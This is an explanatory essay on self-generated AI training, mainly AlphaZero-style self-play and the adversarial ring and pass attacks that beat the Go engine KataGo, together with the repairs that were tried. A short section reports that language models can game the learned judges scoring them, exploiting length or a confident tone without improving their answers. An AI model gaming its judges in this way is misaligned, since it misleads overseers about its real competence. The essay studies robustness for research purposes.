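# Self-generated training: robust competence or hidden brittleness

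## What self-generated training is and what counts as robust

Self-generated training is training in which an AI system, or a copy of it, produces most of the data it learns from. A chess program can learn from games against itself. A language model can learn from solutions it wrote, or from problems it set and then solved. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons developers are drawn to the method. Expert human data is expensive and scarce, and a model learns less from human feedback once it has caught up with the people giving it. How robust the resulting ability is remains an open question. It may hold up on inputs that the system's own training never produced, or the system may score highly in training and still fail in ways that training cannot expose.

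A program that learns the board game Go by playing itself can be both superhuman and brittle. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1, and in 2017 it beat the champion Ke Jie. Experts had thought such play was at least ten years away, as Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play*. Its successor, AlphaZero, used no human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started it from random moves, and within 24 hours it played chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in much the same way and also plays far better than the best humans. Yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo,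 mostly by steering it into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The opponent plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. Human experts have learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it is easy to tell a novice how to defend against it, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

There was a decent argument that self-play would produce robust engines. An engine that trains against itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, so any weakness that is easy to find should lose it games early and be trained away. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

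### The loop

Most forms of self-generated training repeat four steps. The learner *generates* games, answers or problems. A *judge* scores or filters them; the judge may be the rules of a game, a program, a vote or another model. An *update* changes the learner's parameters using those scores. A *store* step selects the data and the version of the learner for the next round.

In self-play, the learner plays against current or past copies of itself. AlphaZero generated 44 million games of chess this way and judged each finished game by the rules as a loss (−1), a draw (0) or a win (+1). The update trained a neural network to predict that result and to prefer the moves that a look-ahead search had favoured. AlphaZero always played its next games with the latest network, whereas its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, kept the old network until a new one had beaten it by a set margin. The choice of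 which network to keep belongs to the store step and determines which opponents the learner faces.

Language models more often train on filtered answers. A 2022 method called STaR set the pattern. As *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) summarises it, the model samples worked solutions, trains on the ones that reach the correct answer, and repeats the process. The filter checks only the final answer, so a lucky guess with bad reasoning passes. In proposer–solver systems, the model also writes the problems.

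Recursive retraining leaves out the judge. A new model simply trains on text or images from the old one. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a short derivation of why this cannot be a route to improvement by itself. Let Q be the distribution of the old model's outputs and R that of its successor. The successor's expected loss on samples from Q is

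H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

where H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, which the successor cannot change, and D(Q‖R) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that reaches zero only when R = Q. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. With a finite sample the successor will drift away from Q, but nothing makes the drift an improvement. The direction has to come from somewhere else, usually the judge.

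### How external is the data?

In reports of learning "without external data", the phrase nearly always means that no person supplied examples of the task. The learner still receives information it did not produce. Silver and colleagues list what AlphaZero received: complete knowledge of the rules, which it used to simulate moves and score finished games; a network structured to match the grid of the board; the typical number of legal moves, which set how much random exploration to add; and a cap on the length of games. Although the list is short, it includes rules that determine the winner without error and with almost no computation.

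Language models start further from zero. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes and solves its own coding problems with "zero data", while a Python interpreter checks that each problem runs and that each answer is right. But the model had already been pretrained on a great deal of human text and code, and this affected the results. Of two starting models of the same size, the one specialised in code began 3.6 points behind in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead after identical training. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding from asking several models to invent tasks without examples. Each model's tasks had a distinct distribution, which the paper attributes to what the model had learned in pretraining.

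Zenil and colleagues judge how closed a training loop is by whether anything independent of the model can prove it wrong. Game rules, a proof checker or a measured running time can do this even when the model generates every training example. The amount of human-written text is a poor guide, since even a large amount may add little if it repeats what the model already represents. In a fully closed loop, everything follows from the model's current state plus random numbers. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) concludes that such a loop cannot systematically increase the information the model carries about the outside world.

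The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so AlphaZero's games added computation but, in the strict sense, no information about chess. The computation turned consequences of the rules into something a network could use in a fraction of a second. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the general point with factoring. A large integer already determines its factors, but finding them can still take enormous work. Self-generated training can accomplish a great deal where the rules are complete and only their consequences need to be worked out. It has much less to offer on a question such as whether a drug is safe, which requires new observations.

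Judges also differ in how much outside information they provide. Chen, Wang and Qu rank proof checkers highest, then tests and program execution, then learned judges such as another language model, and last the model's own confidence. Across the 1,250 papers in their survey, the strength of reported self-improvement roughly follows this ranking, though they call this a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law.

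### Average case, worst case and exploitability

Average-case performance is how well a system does over its usual inputs, weighted by how often they occur. Worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs hardest for it. The two can differ greatly. A program that fails on one input in 100,000 is 99.999 percent reliable in ordinary use, but fails every time against someone who knows that input and can supply it. Rare inputs can also become common without an adversary, under *distribution shift*, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. A *blind spot* is a class of inputs on which a generally strong system fails systematically, rather than through scattered random errors, and which its own training does not reveal.

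For two-player games there is an exact measure of the worst case. Take a symmetric zero-sum game, in which both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss; its value, the average result under perfect play, is 0. Write u(q, p) for the average payoff of an opponent's strategy q against a fixed strategy p. The exploitability of p is then

max over q of u(q, p),

that is, the most that the best possible opponent can win per game. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games, draws a quarter and loses a quarter, for a payoff of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock earns 0 and always playing scissors earns −0.25, so the exploitability is 0.25. Against a uniformly random opponent the same player breaks even and looks flawless. Against its own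 copy it also breaks even, and so does every other strategy in a symmetric game, however bad. An even score in self-play therefore carries no information about exploitability.

In large games nobody can compute the maximum, because that requires searching the whole game, and Go has roughly 10^172 possible states. Researchers instead train an *adversary*, an opponent built to beat one fixed system, and its average score gives a lower bound on exploitability. If colours are assigned at random and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, a 97 percent win rate means an exploitability of at least 0.94 out of 1. Failing to find an adversary proves much less, since a better search might have found one.

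Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) observe in *Approximate Exploitability* that a strong chess program with a single losing line is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns. Every imperfect Go engine can be beaten by some strategy, so worst-case perfection is not a useful standard. Timbers and colleagues suggest also considering how much training an adversary needs. Tseng and colleagues include this in three working criteria for a robust engine: it should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, training an adversary should take a lot of computation, and extra thinking time should let the engine overcome its weaknesses. KataGo fails the first, which is the most informative criterion for self-trained systems.

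### Counting answers with pass@k

Language models call for another measure, because the same model gives different answers to the same question on different tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n answers to a problem, with n at least k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

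1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 it is 56/252, so pass@5 is about 0.78, while pass@1 is only 0.20. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 gives 0.67, and on average it comes out too low. The formula assumes that the answers are independent draws on the same prompt, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out; final scores are averages over many problems.

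Pass@1 reflects how reliably a model solves problems, and pass@k for large k reflects which problems it can solve at all. Codex, the programming model in the 2021 study, solved 28.8 percent of a problem set with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with a hundred. Self-training could raise pass@1 just by making the model produce more often what it could already produce sometimes. Pass@k also assumes a perfect way to pick out the right answer. A further-trained version of Codex solved 44.5 percent of the problems when the sample it rated most probable was chosen from a hundred, but unit tests found a working program among the hundred for 77.5 percent.

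### Four ways to fail

"Brittle" covers several faults, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Chen, Wang and Qu sort the failures of language-model loops into self-confirming judges, collapsing output, narrowing tasks, and continued pursuit of a goal that is no longer worthwhile. Their list has no separate entry for failures in situations that training never reached, which seems to best describe what went wrong in Go. A classification that also covers game engines has to start with these failures.

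Self-play can leave a system unprepared for rare situations. AlphaZero trained on 21 million games of Go, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible positions, so nearly everything it does in a new game is extrapolation. It usually extrapolates superbly. But if it misjudges a whole class of positions, both sides of a self-play game share the mistake and neither exploits it. Only an opponent or test position from outside self-play is likely to reveal the mistake.

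*Loss of diversity* occurs when the training loop removes a learner's ability to produce rare material it could once produce. The best-known form is model collapse, in which a generative model repeatedly trained on its own output loses the tails of its distribution. A proposer can also narrow, writing more and more problems of a familiar type. Scores on common inputs may stay level, so the loss shows up in measures of variety or in pass@k at large k.

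A model can learn to game the judge that scores it, raising its score without improving its answers. Yu and colleagues had nine models judge pairs of answers in which length, formatting or a confident tone favoured the worse one. On average, the models preferred the better answer only 36 to 54 percent of the time. Written scoring criteria raised that to between 64 and 84 percent, which still leaves many errors for a model in training to exploit. Tests and compilers are harder to fool, but a program can pass every test and still be wrong.

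A skill can be robust without transferring to other fields. Silver and colleagues used one algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, and being unable to play Go doesn't make a chess engine brittle. The mistake is to treat success in one field as evidence about another, which is easy to do with language models because they will attempt any task. Self-play research on language models is concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked easily and reliably. High scores there don't show how well the same model would do at creative writing or at forming scientific hypotheses.

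## How self-play trains a game engine and which positions it leaves out

AlphaZero and engines that follow its design, such as KataGo, combine a neural network that instantly evaluates a position with a search that checks the evaluation by looking ahead. Self-play training uses the search results to improve the network.

### The training loop

The network takes a board position and outputs a vector p, which gives a probability for each move, and a number v between −1 and +1, which predicts the result for the player about to move. Training begins with random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

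The search that Silver and colleagues used, Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, choosing at every step the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move a, P(a) is the network's probability for a, N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried a, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as N(a) grows. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and that value updates Q for every move along the path. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training and then chose a move with probability proportional to N(a).

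The visit counts are usually a better guide than p because they take the opponent's replies into account. The network may give a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but if the simulations find a strong reply, Q falls and more of the visits go to other moves. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference in AlphaGo Zero using Elo ratings, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The finished network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move.

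Training then teaches the network to predict what the search found. For each position in a finished game, AlphaZero keeps the search's distribution over moves, π, and the final result, z. It adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted +0.6 in a game it went on to lose, this term is (−1.6)² = 2.56. The second term is smallest when p matches π, and the third penalises large parameters. The updated network guides the next round of searches, which produce better moves and so better targets.

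### Skill from the rules alone

AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games of self-play, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had learned partly from human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

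In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) credited the program's strength to freedom from the limits of human knowledge. A controlled comparison gives this some support. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training.

AlphaZero repeated the feat in chess and shogi. It surpassed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the shogi champion Elmo in under two. In 100-game matches, it then beat Stockfish 28 times and drew 72 games, and it beat Elmo 90 times, drew 2 games and lost 8. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Training was this fast largely because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games.

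The method has since become cheap. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network from random parameters in two and a half days on one machine with eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the machine for the final run cost $43.20. With 100,000 simulations per move, the engine scored 3,251 Elo on a scale calibrated against Stockfish 13 with limited search.

So self-play can produce great skill from little more than the rules. But the opponents in all these matches were trying to play good chess, shogi or Go, and the results measure average-case performance.

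### Why beating the last version is not enough

Self-play trains each version to beat the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, this never produces a stronger player. If the first version always chooses rock, the second learns to always choose paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats its predecessor in every game, so a training log would show only wins. Yet every version has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible, because some opponent beats it every time.

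The average over all versions is much harder to exploit. After 100 rounds the history contains 34 rocks, 33 papers and 33 scissors. Against a player that picks at random from this history, the best strategy is to always choose paper, which scores only 0.34 − 0.33 = 0.01 per game. After n rounds the exploitability is at most 1/n, and the mixture approaches one third of each, which nobody can exploit. A method from 1951 called fictitious play builds this averaging into training by making each new version a best response to the average of all earlier ones. AlphaZero does no such averaging, and it plays with its latest network after training.

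In chess and Go both players see the whole board, so in principle some strategy has zero exploitability without randomizing its moves. Imperfect players can still form cycles. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues proved that a game of this kind, represented as a table of each possible player's results against every other, splits into a *transitive* part and a *cyclic* part. In the transitive part, the score between two players is the difference between their ratings. In the cyclic part, each player's gains against some opponents exactly offset its losses against others.

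Suppose three successive versions of an engine have ratings of 0, 1 and 2, and the cyclic part gives 3 points to version 2 against version 1, to version 3 against version 2, and to version 1 against version 3. Version 2 then beats version 1 by 1 + 3 = 4, and version 3 beats version 2 by the same margin. But version 3 loses to version 1, because its margin is 2 − 3 = −1. Elo ratings cannot represent this cycle because they predict every result from a difference in ratings.

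Balduzzi and colleagues compared self-play with three methods that trained each new player against a mixture of the existing ones. They used Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player secretly divides ten coins among three areas, the larger stake wins each area, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With equal training budgets, self-play did worse than all three methods. The comparison was a little unfair because it included only self-play's final player. When they included every version self-play had produced, it slightly beat two of the three. In Blotto, at least, much of the benefit seems to come from keeping old players.

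They chose their game because it is highly cyclic, but Go also contains enormous cycles, as *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved. The proof treats early moves as messages. If each player can send n bits while a win and a loss are both still possible, there are about 2^n strategies that each announce a number and then win or lose according to a prearranged table. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe has room for 47 such strategies. If Go players use half the board for messages, n is at least 1,000, so some cycle contains at least 2^1000 strategies.

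No one would seriously play these strategies, and the proof doesn't show that strong players meet such cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that cycles are common among middling strategies and rare near perfect play, so that the game is shaped like a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports the same shape in the records of human chess players. In an idealised version of the top, strategies fall into layers, each strategy beats everything in lower layers, and all cycles stay within a layer. A population in which every newcomer must beat all current members will then keep improving if it has at least as many members as there are strategies in the lowest layer it occupies. This is an argument for training against many opponents at once, as DeepMind did with its StarCraft II program.

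KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle does not fit the simple layered model well, because all three would have to share a layer although ordinary ratings put them very far apart. A superhuman engine can evidently still be part of such a cycle.

### Positions that self-play rarely reaches

In self-play, mistakes that both sides share also go unexploited. Exploration adds variety to the positions an engine trains on, but moves that both sides rate as pointless remain rare.

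Self-play may do little to correct a network's mistakes about rare positions. As an example with invented rates, suppose that a class of Go positions in which a large group of stones looks safe but can be captured comes up once in a million games. AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go would contain about 21 examples. The same network plays both sides, so the attacker also rates the group as safe and usually plays elsewhere. If the attacker finds the capture in 5 percent of these games, the chance that it never happens during training is 0.95^21, or about 34 percent.

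If it happens once, and the owner of the group wins the other 20 games, the owner's average result is (20 − 1)/21 = 0.90. That average is the prediction that minimises the squared error in AlphaZero's loss, so the network learns to evaluate a lost position as nearly won. It has fitted its data correctly, but the data come from the engine's games against itself, not from best play.

Self-play puts very little pressure on the engine to fix the error. A perfect fix would win at most one extra self-play game in a million, a gain of less than 0.001 Elo. That is far below the standard errors of around 10 Elo in the matches Braun used to compare training settings. But an opponent who knows how to bring about the position can do so in game after game.

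This arithmetic leaves out generalisation. A network usually learns to handle a rare class of positions from similar positions that are common. It goes wrong when the right answer for the similar positions is wrong for the rare one, for instance when a group is in danger but groups that look like it are nearly always safe.

More search may not help the engine either, since the network's move probabilities guide the search. Suppose the network gives the capturing move a probability of 0.001 and some other move 0.9. By the selection formula above, if the two start with equal Q, the search first tries the capturing move after about 900 simulations, so an 800-simulation search never tries it. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root of the tree so that training games include some unexpected moves, but a capture several moves ahead gets no added noise and far fewer simulations.

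In practice, self-play seems to cover sensible play very well. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the 12 chess openings humans play most often and played them all frequently in training. It also beat Stockfish in matches that started from them. There were odd gaps during training, however. Human beginners learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run right across a Go board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

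Braun accidentally caused a coverage failure and measured it. An earlier version of the chess system searched the late stages of long games only lightly and left them out of its main training data, to prevent noisy positions from very long endings from dominating that data. The engine then often failed to turn winning positions into wins before the limit on game length. The system labelled these unfinished games using a shallow search, and the unreliable labels made the next network worse at finishing games. At the worst point, 27 to 32 percent of games hit the limit, and 36 to 38 percent of new training positions carried a label from a cut-off game. The engine recovered after fully searched endgames were put back into the data, but several other changes happened at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Braun could spot this fault because it affected so many games,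 but these figures would not have revealed a fault that affects one game in a million.

### Changing where games start and what the search looks for

One remedy is to start some training games from positions that self-play would otherwise neglect. Several methods do this or change the search to similar effect. Researchers have reported that these methods improve playing strength, but have not trained an adversary to look for remaining weaknesses.

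KataGo starts some of its self-play games after a few moves sampled from its own network, and others from slightly altered positions from past games. This evidently isn't enough for worst-case robustness, since KataGo lost to Wang and colleagues' adversary. A later method, Go-Exploit (2023), starts many games from positions chosen at random from an archive of earlier games or searches. In tests on Connect Four and 9×9 Go, it learned from fewer games than AlphaZero and played more strongly.

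Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, argue that random choice becomes wasteful as training goes on, because the engine has already mastered most of the archive. Their method chooses positions by *regret*, the average squared gap between the engine's evaluations and the final result:

R(t) = 1/(T − t) · Σ (Vᵢ − z)²,

where the sum runs from move t to the end of the game at move T, and Vᵢ is the search's value for the move it chose at move i. A small extra network ranks positions by likely regret, including some that the search considered but the game never reached. Half of all training games then start from the high-regret archive.

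Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, the method beat AlphaZero by an average of 77 Elo and Go-Exploit by 89. It also improved an already strong 9×9 Go network, raising its win rate against a KataGo network of the same depth from 69.3 to 78.2 percent after 40 more rounds of training, while ordinary AlphaZero training and Go-Exploit left it at about 70 percent. The average regret of archived Go positions fell from 0.655 on entry to 0.296 on removal, so the engine was correcting at least some of its mistakes.

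Tsai and colleagues describe this as an improvement in robustness as well as efficiency, but better results against KataGo's normal play are evidence of strength rather than robustness. Regret can also miss a mistake that both sides share. In the invented Go example, the network values the doomed group at about 0.90. In the 20 games where nobody attacks the group, the squared gap is (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01, so the position appears well understood. In the single game with the capture, the gap is (0.90 + 1)² = 3.61. The method would then replay the position many times, but only because self-play had already produced the capture.

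Braun also started about half of the training games from archived positions, favoring those where search had sharply corrected the network's evaluation, but did not measure the effect of this choice separately.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes the search. Normally the simulations keep improving both players' moves. Joshi's version stops improving the opponent's replies after a few visits (five, in the setting proposed for training) and then samples from the replies found so far. The engine therefore plans against an opponent that searches each position only briefly, and it favors positions where a brief search is misleading. Because the opponent in self-play is the same network, the games come to include many positions that the network misjudges. In one of them, which ordinary search had avoided, the network's evaluation was 0.004 (level), while the objective evaluation was −0.82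 (close to lost).

At settings suitable for generating training games, the new search scored 37 wins, 46 draws and 17 losses against the old one, an advantage of 70 Elo. In odds chess, where the engine starts without a piece, it added about 150 Elo against human players online. Joshi suggests that training on such games could make engines harder to attack, but did not train a network to test this. The method also relies on a longer search finding what a shorter one missed. If both searches give the same wrong evaluation of a position, nothing in the method steers play towards it.

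## Adversarial attacks on Go engines and the attempts to repair them

Wang and colleagues found two blind spots in KataGo by training adversaries against it. One was easy to patch. Tseng and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later tested three repairs for the other, a failure to judge ring-shaped groups of stones, but none of them eliminated it.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

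The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but they could not see its parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of an engine has this much access. During the games, the adversary could only place stones or pass. KataGo stayed fixed throughout, so it could not learn from its losses.

Wang and colleagues adapted the AlphaZero training loop to train an adversary. The adversary started from random play, with a network of about 1 million parameters compared with KataGo's 47 million. It played against KataGo instead of against itself, and it trained only on its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

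Unlike in self-play, the search also sampled replies from the move probabilities of KataGo's network rather than the adversary's own. The adversary could therefore plan around the moves KataGo was likely to make, including bad ones. This shortcut ignores the search KataGo runs before choosing a move. A more exact version reran that search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplied the computation by the number of visits KataGo was using, so the main experiments used the shortcut.

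Wang and colleagues first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo from the engine's published training history, because an adversary that loses every game has little to learn from. Once it was winning more than half its games, they switched it to a stronger version. After it reached the latest network, they raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or an estimated 14 percent or so of the compute used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues later estimated KataGo's training compute more carefully and put the share at 10 percent. An earlier version of the adversary, trained for roughly half as long, was almost as effective.

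The finished adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that this network is superhuman at about 128 visits or more. KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, which take more than an hour on a good home computer.

One of the researchers, a Go novice, was among the amateurs who beat this adversary, winning by 36.5 points and again by 65.5. The adversary played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ended with a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, which probably hurt its play, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have made much difference.

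### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid. The game ends when both players pass, and each scores points for their stones on the board and for empty areas that only their stones enclose. When people play, they usually agree which stones could not have escaped capture and remove them before counting. The rules for computer Go omit this step and count every stone still on the board, so a player has to capture hopeless enemy stones before passing.

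The first adversary exploited this difference. It secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo, playing without search, passed as if it had already won. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and most of KataGo's apparent territory did not count because of the adversary's stray stones. This adversary won 99.9 percent of its games after training with 0.13 percent of KataGo's compute. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 135 points, one move before it lost by 86.

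Wang and colleagues say they ran KataGo under the computer rules it had trained on, with its options for human-style play switched off. Its losses were therefore real errors, although some observers thought it had simply played by human conventions, under which it would have won. But the trick no longer worked when KataGo used 32 visits per move, and a hand-written rule against passing too early stopped it completely.

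That rule created a small weakness. In some positions passing is the only good move, and another adversary learned to set these up. Wang and colleagues kept the rule anyway and trained a new adversary from scratch, which discovered the ring attack.

### The cyclic attack

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the grid form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A surrounded group can survive by connecting to a safe group, capturing some of the stones around it, or enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes.

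The adversary begins with a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. The group looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that link up into a ring. Over many moves, the adversary builds a loose wall around the outside, trapping the ring between the wall and the small group in the middle. Then it fills the ring's liberties. KataGo could normally save the ring by capturing the group inside, which has few liberties. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until it can no longer save the ring, and losing those stones decides the game.

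In one game that Wang and colleagues describe, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The small group appeared at move 20, and the adversary started to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this one, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game and drops sharply shortly before the capture, often one move before.

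The adversary learned the ring attack fairly late in training. About two-fifths of the way through, it was winning with a different trick, in which KataGo built a very large group and overlooked that the group was running out of liberties. This worked against KataGo's network alone but hardly ever against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The ring attack replaced it soon afterwards, but didn't beat KataGo reliably at high visits until near the end of training. KataGo therefore had several weaknesses, and the final attack by Wang and colleagues exploited the one that search did least to correct.

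### Other engines and human players

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other strong self-play engines that it had not trained against. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either engine, and the adversary was still choosing its moves based on KataGo's expected replies. Timbers and colleagues had meanwhile trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero, which it beat in 65 percent of games at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimated that the replica's strength was between that of a top-300 professional and a slightly superhuman level.

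People were much better than the program at adapting the attack to other engines. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat practically anyone, and he beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used ring attacks against several more engines, including FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is not public.

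The attack therefore probably does not depend on a quirk in one set of network parameters. The ring attack is a plan that people can understand, explain and repeat, unlike the small pixel changes that fool image classifiers, which are usually meaningless to a person.

### Three repairs

KataGo's developer, David Wu, tried to fix the problem in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions in the adversary's games. Five months later, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained it further against the new networks, and it won 47 percent of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

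Tseng and colleagues then studied three repairs: more of Wu's seeded positions, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each. The last column compares the total compute used to train the adversary, including earlier versions it built on, with the compute used to train the engine.

| Engine | Attack | Engine's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute relative to engine's |
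|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | | 65,536 | 56% | |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% | |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
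| | | 4,096 | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

By the end of 2023, a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games started from ring positions, including some that online players had found. The resulting network never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8 percent as much compute as the defence, it won up to 92 percent of its games with only a slight change in strategy.

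They also found the "gift" attack, which does not involve rings. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones where it would normally take one back, but here the recapture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses the extra time to rescue a group that should have been dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids.

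*Positional adversarial training*, a web page of annotated games from the project, follows one such game. By move 24, KataGo estimated its winning chances at 98 percent. It began giving away pairs of stones at move 206, at first harmlessly. When it did so at moves 344 and 366, each mistake brought a dead group back to life, and KataGo lost the game because of the two together.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to the training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the ring attack's from 65 percent to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May network by making the ring bigger. Because they started from an existing adversary, this took 293 more processor-days, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the network. Pelrine reproduced the bigger ring by hand on his third attempt,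 against the December network at 4,096 visits.

Wu's positions came from attacks that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues tried to exhaust the possible attacks by training KataGo and an adversary in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

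At 256 visits, KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games against each adversary it trained on. Yet the next adversary beat it with a different attack, always on a ring of stones. The attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside it. To a human player these are minor variations with the same simple defence, but training on one did not reliably protect KataGo from the next.

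The nine defences took 282 processor-days in total, and the nine attacks took 5,114. Defending against a known attack therefore took far less compute than finding a new one. Nine rounds did not close the gap, but Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually do so, particularly if researchers could find them with less compute.

KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it needs many layers to connect distant parts of the board. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches and can relate any two of them directly, so it might be better at recognising a ring of stones as a whole. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

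The original adversary, which had never played a transformer, beat the transformer in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After more training, the adversary won 78 percent, even at 65,536 visits. The attack's high relative compute in the table is a little misleading, because the transformer had only 563 processor-days of training, compared with 409 for the attack's additional training.

### How much harder the attacks became

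The repairs made KataGo harder to beat. At 4,096 visits, an attack won 97 percent of its games against the original network, while the best attack on the May 2024 network won 75 percent. From the early progress of their retrained adversary, Wang and colleagues guessed that it might need about 10,000 processor-days of training to win 90 percent of its games against the May 2023 network. About 1,200 had been enough to win 94 percent against the unrepaired KataGo.

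Such forecasts are unreliable, though. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked against deep search. The attack on the May 2024 network was still improving when Tseng and colleagues stopped it to save money.

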